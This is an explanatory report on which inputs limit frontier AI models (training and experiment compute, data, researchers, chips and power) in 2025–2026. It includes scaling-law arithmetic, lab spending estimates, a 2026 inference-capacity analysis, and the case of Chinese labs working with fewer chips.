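# What limits frontier AI models: data, compute, research and infrastructure in 2025 and since

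## What goes into a frontier model and what counts as a bottleneck

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. It is a large neural network that reads and writes text and code and, increasingly, carries out long tasks with software tools. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the leading models. To build them, these companies need computing power, data for the models to learn from, researchers who know how to train them, and chips in buildings with enough electricity to run them. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks the industry's inputs, finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

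In 2025 the companies and outside observers disagreed about which of these inputs was holding back better models. The answer affects how well anyone can forecast AI. If the limit is chips and power stations, construction schedules give a fair idea of what is coming. Progress that depends on new ideas is harder to predict, because one laboratory could make a major advance in a month, or years could pass without much. The disagreement was partly about facts and partly due to people using the word "bottleneck" to mean different things.

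### From raw text to a working model

Developers rarely publish a full account of how they made their models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives one for a family of six open models. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. A token is about three quarters of an English word. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors. The K2 team pretrained its flagship model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge and uses most of the compute, so a mistake here can waste a lot of compute, and the team settled its main choices beforehand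 in small experiments. It then trained the model on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, a stage it calls mid-training, and extended the length of text the model can process at once to 512,000 tokens.

Post-training turns the result into a useful model. The K2 Team made five copies of the flagship and trained each by reinforcement learning in one domain, such as search, tool use or scientific reasoning. A copy attempts a task in a sandbox or with a simulated user, a program scores the outcome, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. A set of tasks with such an automatic scorer is called a reinforcement learning environment. The team merged the five copies into one model in minutes, then looked for remaining gaps and closed them with a final round of training on demonstrations. Post-training took 13.3 days of running time in total.

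It is still unclear how much compute should go to reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to about 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. These models are much smaller than frontier models, so the upward trend is more informative than the percentages.

The last stage is inference, which means running the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. Inference competes with the earlier stages for chips. This competition is increasing, as demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to a May 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

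### The inputs

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Experiment compute is the computing power that researchers use for trials, as opposed to the final training of a released model or serving users. Outsiders tend to overlook it, though it is far larger than the compute used for final training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only 9.6% went to the final runs of released models. The shares at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest of the spending went to experiments, generating training data and models that were never released. Because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, the final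 runs' share of operations is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending.

On those figures, OpenAI could have doubled its spending on final runs by cutting the rest of its research compute by about a ninth, but it did not. Either its managers thought the experiments were worth more, or something other than money, such as a lack of good data, made bigger final runs unattractive.

Data covers the text for pretraining and the environments for reinforcement learning. Some of it now comes from models. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2 pretraining text were synthetic, meaning that a model had written or rewritten them. Researchers choose the experiments, read the results and write the code.

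The physical plant consists of the chip factories, chips, data centres and power lines that supply computing power. Analysts measure its capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. The world had around 20 million H100-equivalents by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and OpenAI was using perhaps 10% to 15% of the operational supply at the end of 2025.

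### Counting training compute

A simple rule connects the size of a model and its data to its training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains the factor in the same way, as one forward and one backward pass. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs

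6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Ten thousand H100 chips running at 30% of their peak speed would finish that computation in a little over three weeks. Renting them would cost roughly $8 million to $17 million at the prices Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. This estimate covers a single training run that works the first time and uses a recipe that is already known.

Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, so only those active parameters count in the estimate. The K2 flagship activates 23.6 billion per token, so its pretraining took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the full 375 billion would overstate the figure by a factor of sixteen. The rule fits reinforcement learning less well, because the model has to write out its attempts before it can learn from them.

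The rule leaves open how to divide a given budget between a bigger model and more data. Researchers use scaling laws to decide. These are formulas, fitted to experimental results, that relate a model's error to its size, data and training compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the first influential answer, favoured a larger model over more data. It recommended that developers with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

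In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) overturned the earlier rule for dividing compute between model size and data. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. To test this, they used the same amount of compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times the data. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the field's rule of thumb.

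Put that ratio into the compute rule and the demand for data follows. If tokens = 20 × parameters, then parameters = tokens ÷ 20, and

training compute ≈ 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens².

Compute grows with the square of the data, so 100 times the compute calls for 10 times the data and a model 10 times as large. Hoffmann and colleagues similarly project that a model with 1 billion parameters needs 1.21 × 10²⁰ FLOP and 20.2 billion tokens, and that one with 10 billion parameters needs 1.23 × 10²² FLOP and 205.1 billion tokens. Until GPT-5, OpenAI raised training compute by around 100 times with each whole-numbered GPT generation, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Ten times more text for each generation is hard to supply when the stock of public human writing grows slowly.

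Developers now train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The 20-to-1 ratio minimises the cost of training but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards, which is lower for a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* lists 214 for Meta's Llama 3-70B in 2024 and 484 per active parameter for the Chinese model Kimi K2 in 2025. The ratio for the K2-Horizon flagship, which is unrelated to Kimi, is about 640. In the worked example above, a developer following the old ratio would have trained a model of about 220 billion parameters on 4.5 trillion tokens. Using 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens instead takes more than twice the data for a model less than half the size. As long as ratios keep rising, demand for data grows faster than the square-root rule implies. However, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites work in which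 higher-quality data lowered the best ratio.

Raw operations also miss something, because methods improve. Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated from more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 that the requirement had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. That is a little under a threefold gain per year. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained. If today's methods are three times as efficient as those of a reference year, then

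6 × 10²⁴ FLOP × 3 = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute.

A single multiplier is convenient, but it is accurate only if a better method helps by the same factor at every scale, and the benefit of many methods changes with scale.

### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

When someone in the industry names a bottleneck, they may mean the input whose increase would most improve the next model, which is the marginal sense. They may mean an input that no one can buy in time at any price because of its lead time, the delay between deciding to pay for capacity and being able to use it. Or they may be reporting what their colleagues complain about.

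A hypothetical lab plans to release a model in a year. Its staff have estimated how many points 10% more of each input would add to the model's score on an internal test.

| Input | Gain from 10% more | Time to get more | Complaints from staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1 point | 24 months; the new site is waiting for a grid connection | Few |
| Experiment compute | 1 point | Two weeks, by taking chips from customer service | Constant; jobs queue for five days |
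| Reinforcement learning environments | 3 points | Six weeks, from contractors | Few |
| Researchers | Half a point | Four months | Some |

In the marginal sense, this lab's bottleneck is environments. In the lead-time sense, it is a grid connection, which money can't secure before the release. Its staff will say the problem is experiment compute. A journalist who interviews the head of research, the head of infrastructure and an engineer will get three different but honest answers, namely data, electricity and compute.

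The right action also depends on the sense of "bottleneck". The lab should order environments this week. It should also sign a contract for power now, although that power won't help this model. It may do best to leave the queue alone if shortening it means turning away paying customers to gain one point.

Complaints about shortages are the easiest evidence of a bottleneck to get, but also the weakest. At the launch of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had been short of compute for years and that every team had people whose output depended on their share of the chips. In Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he says that dividing up the chips causes the company's fiercest arguments. His account shows that compute is scarce inside OpenAI. But researchers don't usually pay for chips themselves, and people ask for more of a free and useful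 thing at almost any level of supply, so their complaints cannot show that another billion dollars of chips would improve the next model more than another billion dollars of data.

Whether a shortage is a hard limit also depends on whether the question is about one lab or the whole field. A lab such as OpenAI can get more chips at short notice by outbidding another, but the labs together cannot get more than the factories have already made.

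The phrase "hitting a wall" caused similar confusion, as Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* pointed out in 2025. Some people meant that the scaling laws had broken down, but Epoch AI saw little public evidence for that. Others meant that the next increase in scale was harder to supply than the last, an argument it found compelling.

### Inputs that replace each other and inputs that do not

Whether there is a single bottleneck depends on how the inputs combine. Chips and electricity are needed in nearly fixed proportions, so a data centre with 100,000 chips and power for 60,000 can run only 60,000, and buying more chips doesn't help. Power is then the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits output so that more of the others adds little.

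Other inputs can substitute for each other to some extent. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with a formula in which one part of a model's error shrinks as the model grows, another shrinks as the data grows, and a third stays fixed. A developer short of data can therefore reduce the error somewhat by training a larger model, but the part that depends on data stays the same, and each increase in size helps less than the one before. Developers can also use compute to generate synthetic data, such as text or tasks that people would otherwise have had to supply.

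*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates new methods that help at any scale from those that help little at a small scale and a lot at a large one. The first kind can substitute for compute, so a lab with fewer chips can use it to catch up. The second kind makes chips more valuable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the historical efficiency gain came from scale-dependent methods, and may owe more to growing compute budgets than to a steady stream of inventions. If so, the yearly multiplier in the effective-compute formula would shrink if compute stopped growing, and much of the past gain could not be credited to either ideas or compute alone.

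More researchers, or AI systems doing researchers' work, might make up for a shortage of experiment compute, or they might just add to the experiments waiting to run. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, and estimates of it for AI research disagree.

### The four positions

OpenAI's leaders are the loudest in arguing that computing power is the bottleneck. Epoch AI also argued this in *AI in 2030*, a study commissioned by Google DeepMind, because there was enough data for several more years of growth and the best new methods are ways of using more compute. OpenAI has an interest in promoting this view, as it was raising enormous sums for data centres. Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win* quotes Brockman as saying there is "not going to be enough compute in the world", but his remark is also about serving customers,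 which is a different shortage from the one that limits the quality of a new model.

**Training data.** People who were disappointed by the very large pretraining runs of 2024 and early 2025 mostly blamed a lack of good text, according to *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The essay also described reinforcement learning as limited by the supply of useful environments, which is a newer version of the view that data is the bottleneck.

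**Ideas and researchers.** Some researchers see these as the bottleneck because they doubt that scaling up present methods will be enough. Others reach the same view from recent progress. Redwood Research judged that a model trained with GPT-4's compute and 2025 methods would not be much worse than that year's frontier systems.

Analysts of the supply chain tend to see **chips, electricity and construction** as the bottleneck. Redwood Research expected growth in training compute to slow by around 2029 because of a lack of investment or chip factories, and Epoch AI counted shortages of chips or energy among the more credible reasons for a slowdown before 2030. This view is compatible with the first position, because someone can believe both that more compute would improve models most, which makes it a bottleneck in the marginal sense, and that nobody can have it until the substations are finished.

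## The case that computing power is the limit

The leading labs argue that more chips let a company train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers, whose payments then buy more chips. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) describes the commercial side of this cycle, in which better models do more valuable work, people use them more, and wider use brings revenue, feedback and a clearer view of demand. A lab that runs short of chips has to decide whether to slow down training, run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers.

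OpenAI ran short of chips in February 2025 as it released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company was "out of GPUs", the chips that train and run most AI models. Customers on the most expensive plan got GPT-4.5 at once, while those on the ordinary paid plan had to wait for OpenAI to add tens of thousands more chips. Altman's remark is good evidence that OpenAI lacked the capacity to run the model for everyone who had paid, but OpenAI had already trained it by then.

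OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, made the commercial argument in January 2026 by comparing the company's computing capacity with its revenue in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). Capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Briefly's *OpenAI is still figuring out how to make money* quotes Friar's conclusion that more compute "would have led to faster customer adoption and monetization". Capacity and revenue did grow at similar rates, but they would also have done so if OpenAI simply spent its revenue on compute. The match is also weaker after accounting for better chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold over those two years, which means revenue per unit of computing power fell by roughly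 40%.

### One pool of chips

In a May 2026 interview, transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, described how the company divides its chips. Anthropic rents chips designed by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and spent years writing software that lets it move work between them. It uses all three kinds to develop models, support its own employees' work and serve customers, so running more experiments leaves less chip time for customers.

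Rao describes reinforcement learning as inference in a sandbox with a reward attached, so when Anthropic's engineers make a model cheaper to run, they also make the next round of training cheaper.

Each team at Anthropic makes its case for more chips, and managers compare the likely returns. The company always reserves a minimum amount of compute for model development, even when this makes service worse for customers. Rao adds that if Anthropic's own staff stopped using its models, this would free enough compute to serve "billions of dollars of revenue". This is better evidence than a complaint about queues, because Anthropic is giving up revenue to keep those chips on internal work. However, Rao is the company's finance chief and has an interest in persuading investors.

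Rao warns equally clearly of the opposite danger: "If you buy too much compute, you go out of business." Anthropic plans its purchases over one to two years, over which a small change in weekly growth makes a very large difference to demand. In the first quarter of 2026 its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, according to Epoch AI. A company that had ordered enough chips in 2024 to serve that growth would have risked going out of business if the growth had not come. Some of what labs call a compute shortage results from cautious orders placed a year or two earlier.

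### What the labs spend it on

The best breakdown of a frontier lab's compute spending is still Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, which puts the total at about $7 billion, including $5 billion for research and development. Epoch AI used press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that meant two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending.

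Less than a tenth of that $5 billion paid for the final training of released models, as Denain and Wu reported. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of it. Epoch AI puts its training at 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Taking values near the middle of those ranges and $2 per chip-hour,

65,000 chips × 120 days × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $370 million.

These figures are uncertain, but not by enough to make the final training runs the larger cost. The investor documents dated from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of that year were projections. If OpenAI spread its research costs over four years instead of two, research and development compute would come to $7 billion, and the final runs would be about 7% of that. The inference figure also probably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

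Since then, the share of compute used to serve customers has grown. According to reported figures in Epoch AI's chip-user data, OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025, split roughly evenly between research and development and inference. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies on press reports of $4.1 billion spent on training models in 2025 and of a gross margin that implies about $2.7 billion for inference.

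| Company and year | Research and development | Inference | Research and development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | about $2.7 billion | about 60% |

OpenAI's research budget still grew by more than half. Serving customers just grew much faster, and took about two thirds of the added spending.

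For 2026 there are good figures for total spending but only hints about the split. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute, three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, which Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates was 1.72 times its compute expense. That makes the expense about $9.9 billion for the quarter, more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025.

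In 2025 Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on compute and took in $4.5 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), citing the company's prospectus, reports that by the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic was taking in just over two dollars for each dollar it spent on compute. If serving customers had still cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue, as it did in 2025, serving them in the third quarter would have taken $10.2 billion of compute. That exceeds the company's entire compute bill for the quarter, including research. So Anthropic must have started earning much more from each chip, through cheaper inference, higher prices, or both.

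### Why GPT-5 was a smaller run than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is some evidence against the view that progress comes from ever larger training runs. OpenAI released it in August 2025, about six months after GPT-4.5, and it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Yet Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train it than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT to use less than its predecessor.

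Until the autumn of 2024, most developers used around a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Researchers then found ways to get much more out of reinforcement learning, which led to "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering it. Epoch AI judges that tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In its example, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, so tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost another $4 million.

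At those prices, any lab would spend on post-training first. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods also let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance for $22 million instead of $202 million. It warns that the tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. But a large model is slow and expensive to run through practice tasks, and the methods were new enough to need a lot of trial and error. OpenAI would have needed more compute for experiments, more good practice tasks, and more time. Time was short because Anthropic's models kept beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, although Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered.

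OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on track to reach about $9 billion in 2025, up from $5 billion, even as the final training run for its flagship model shrank. The extra compute went to experiments. This fits the argument that compute is the limit, provided "compute" includes experiments. It also fits the argument that data is the limit, since a shortage of good practice tasks was one reason OpenAI did not extend the training run.

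The models that followed GPT-4 are strong evidence against the simpler claim that the largest training run produces the best model. In the first two and a half years, most of the best ones used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, although the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was one of the models that used more, and it didn't clearly beat its rivals.

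Post-training could not stay cheaper to scale than pretraining for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, spending of $2 million would reach $200 million in eight months, after which tripling post-training would cost as much as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5 used.

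### The shortage of 2026

By the spring of 2026, the clearest shortage was of computing power for inference. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens the world could produce and compared that with possible demand.

The supply estimate covers Nvidia's two newest chip systems, the GB200 and GB300. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million chips in these systems by the end of 2025, which made up around 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumed that all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and that each user received at least 35 tokens a second, about the slowest speed that feels acceptable. Kimi K2.6 is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. It has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token.

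Answering a request takes two steps. The chips first read the whole input at once, and the limit there is how fast they can do arithmetic. They then write the answer one token at a time, and for each token they have to fetch the model, 500 gigabytes of it, from memory. Here the limit is how fast the memory can deliver. One fetch can serve many users at once, so providers handle requests in batches. For a rack of 72 chips with B users, each sending 8,000 tokens and receiving 1,000, Epoch AI's simplified model gives

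time per batch ≈ 1.5 × B milliseconds, or 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds, whichever is longer.

Memory and arithmetic limit the rack equally at about 869 users. Below that, memory is the limit, and added users share the same fetch of the model. Above it, arithmetic limits the rack to 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 a second. Real machines produce fewer, and Epoch AI settled on about 400,000 a second per GB200 rack after fitting its mathematical model to 111 measured runs. That comes to 20 billion tokens a second across all the racks.

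Capacity falls steeply as inputs get longer, from 6 billion tokens a second when each request carries 25,000 tokens of input, a typical size for AI coding tools, to 500 million at 128,000 tokens. The growth in demand is coming from software agents that read large amounts of code before each step, and these agents are also the heaviest users of long inputs.

Estimates of demand are much rougher. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens at Kimi's prices. About 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If the same share of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers used AI at Meta's or Apple's rate, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Google's token counts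 and an estimate for all providers both suggest that use is growing about tenfold a year, while capacity is growing about 3.4-fold.

Demand therefore gains on capacity by a factor of about 2.9 each year (10 ÷ 3.4). If both rates hold, and both estimates describe the same starting date, the crossing points are:

| Input per request | Capacity, tokens per second | High demand estimate overtakes it | Low demand estimate overtakes it |
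|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | after 1.5 years | after 4.3 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | after 5 months | after 3.2 years |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | already has | after 10 months |

That range is very wide. There may be enough spare computing power for years if requests are short, but none if they are long. The estimate leaves out more than half of the world's AI computing power, which understates supply, but it also assumes that none of the chips counted are used for training, which overstates it. Kimi K2.6 is probably smaller than GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model, which would therefore produce fewer tokens on the same chips. However, methods for running models keep improving. Epoch AI expects the price of tokens from the largest models to rise while ordinary users move to smaller models that keep getting better.

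Market prices are more convincing evidence than the model. Epoch AI found that the price of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen about 30% by May 2026. New chips usually offer about 30% more computing for the money each year, so rents on existing ones should have been falling. Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at busy hours and gave them incentives to work at quiet ones. It also agreed to pay SpaceX's xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the capacity of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second data centre. Counting only Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour, about twice the top of the usual range, but the second site lowers the true figure by an unknown amount.

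The cost of the shortage appeared in Anthropic's accounts that autumn. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that it had bought $5.0 billion of compute, about half of its compute expense for the quarter, on short commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than the same compute on contracts of several years. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of the expensive compute. This fall is a better measure of the shortage than the loss, because $2.0 billion of the quarter's costs were non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

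Anthropic paid a premium for chips it could use immediately and still made an adjusted profit. This is some of the best evidence of a compute shortage, because the company had every reason to buy less if the chips weren't worth the price. The purchase doesn't show how much of that compute improved the next model.

OpenAI's record in the same year is more mixed. It was planning to spend as much as $600 billion on compute by 2030. But Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*, relays reports that it had missed its target of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, and several monthly revenue targets after that. Friar answered in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026) that the company was beating its plan "at the highest level". Both could be true if businesses wanted more coding help than OpenAI could serve while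 growth in casual chat slowed. But a lack of chips can't explain all of OpenAI's slower growth if it also missed its user target.

### Who uses the other chips

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. The world had bought about 20 million, but some were still in boxes or unfinished buildings. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if chips take three months to go from sale to use, and about 12 million if they take six. The three labs therefore had 20% to 30% of the running chips. Adding the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably still leaves the share under half.

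Most of the world's AI chips were used for other purposes. Google rents much of its capacity to outside customers, and both Google and Meta use much of their own to choose which posts, videos and advertisements to show people. Smaller developers and companies running open-weight models also use some chips, and others are used for biology, robotics and image generation.

The world probably had enough chips for better frontier models in 2025, since it had several times as many as the three labs were using. The labs could have had more by paying more, as they did in 2026. In 2025, a single lab was therefore limited by how much it was willing to risk spending when its revenue might not arrive. Other companies were already using the remaining chips. Meta, for example, uses its chips for advertising systems that make a lot of money, and a lab that wants those chips has to offer more than they earn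 in their current use.

The room for this sort of growth is running out. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the operational total at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold. Suppose both labs keep up that pace from a 20% share. Their share is then multiplied by 4/3 each year:

20% × (4/3)^2.5 ≈ 41%, and 20% × (4/3)^5 ≈ 84%.

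At some point on that path the labs will already have most of the chips, so they can no longer gain more by outbidding other buyers and can grow only as fast as the chip and construction industries allow. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth from there would require the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically. It doesn't expect progress to stop if growth slows, since the stock of chips would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat, and labs can train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

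Brockman's claim that the world doesn't have enough compute was therefore wrong about the stock of chips in 2025, but it could well be right by the end of the decade.

### Skilled teams with fewer chips

Chinese labs offer something close to an experiment, because they have strong researchers but US export controls have kept them from buying Nvidia's best chips. They should be well behind if compute is the limit, and should keep up if skill can make up for having less of it.

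In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had put the final training of the model underneath R1 at about 2.8 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with US rules. At $2 an hour, that is about $5.6 million. DeepSeek had said plainly that this figure left out earlier research and experiments. Many commentators still took it as the cost of catching up with OpenAI, which made it seem that computing power was not the limit.

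The budgets of two other Chinese companies, which Denain and Wu took from stock market documents covering about a year up to mid- or late 2025, give a better idea of the gap. MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute, and Z.ai spent $216 million. OpenAI's 2024 budget was about 35 times MiniMax's and 23 times Z.ai's.

Single runs differ less. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025, had 32 billion active parameters and 484 training tokens for each, or about 15.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule its pretraining took

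6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, took 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, three to seventeen times as much.

The Chinese labs' lag is short given this disadvantage. Epoch AI rates models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In May 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, which scored 152. GPT-5 had scored about the same in August 2025, so the best open-weight model was about nine months behind. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 8 points higher. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

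The nine-month lag suggests that clever researchers can't fully make up for a lack of chips, but also that the lab with the most chips won't necessarily pull away. Better methods partly explain why the lag isn't longer, but at the threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, nine months of progress only cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2.3. If the gap in Moonshot's budget is similar to the gap at MiniMax or Z.ai, that leaves much unexplained.

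One explanation is that followers skip expensive experiments. A frontier lab runs hundreds of them to learn which ideas work at scale, while a lab nine months behind can read the papers, hear the rumours and study the finished product. If this is right, followers should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was much closer to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on Hailuo, its line of video models. Without Hailuo's training runs, it falls to about Z.ai's level, though this understates the true share because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Three companies are too few to settle the question, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

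Followers can also use distillation, which means sending many questions to a stronger model and training their own model on its answers. Anthropic has said that MiniMax did this with Claude and collected more than 13 million exchanges, more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek or Moonshot. Z.ai may also have distilled Claude, because its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, although GLM-5 could have learned to do that from AI-written text on the web.

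Anthropic's compute went into all of those 13 million answers, so a model distilled from them is partly a product of Anthropic's chips. The nine-month lag therefore measures how quickly a skilled team can follow a developer with more compute, not how far that team would get alone.

A new US rule may provide a cleaner test of whether compute is the limit. Chinese labs have been able to use Nvidia chips in data centres abroad without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *The Business Times* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access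 entirely. It would have the same researchers and methods but fewer chips, so a slowdown of that size would be the best evidence yet that compute limits even a very good team. However, the same report describes a crackdown on distillation, so Moonshot may also lose the ability to train on other models' answers at about the same time, which would make it harder to attribute a slowdown to the loss of chips.

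## The case that training data is the limit

Chip factories produce more computing power every year, but the amount of text people write grows only a little. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer needs more text to make good use of more compute. If compute keeps growing faster than text, the labs will eventually own chips they can't use for pretraining, because they will have nothing new to train on.

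Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, said in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end", according to The Star's *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (2024). His reason was that compute keeps growing while "the data is not growing because we have but one internet", as quoted in Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. He called data the fossil fuel of AI. Benzinga's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Rings Alarm Bells* quotes him as saying, "We've achieved peak data and there will be no more."

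Sutskever was talking about pretraining on human text, and he didn't predict that AI would stop improving. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"* lists the alternatives he suggested in the same talk: software agents, synthetic data and more compute at inference. He also had a financial interest in the argument. His new company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised more than $1 billion, and a start-up with far fewer chips than OpenAI looks like a better investment if bigger pretraining runs are no longer the way forward.

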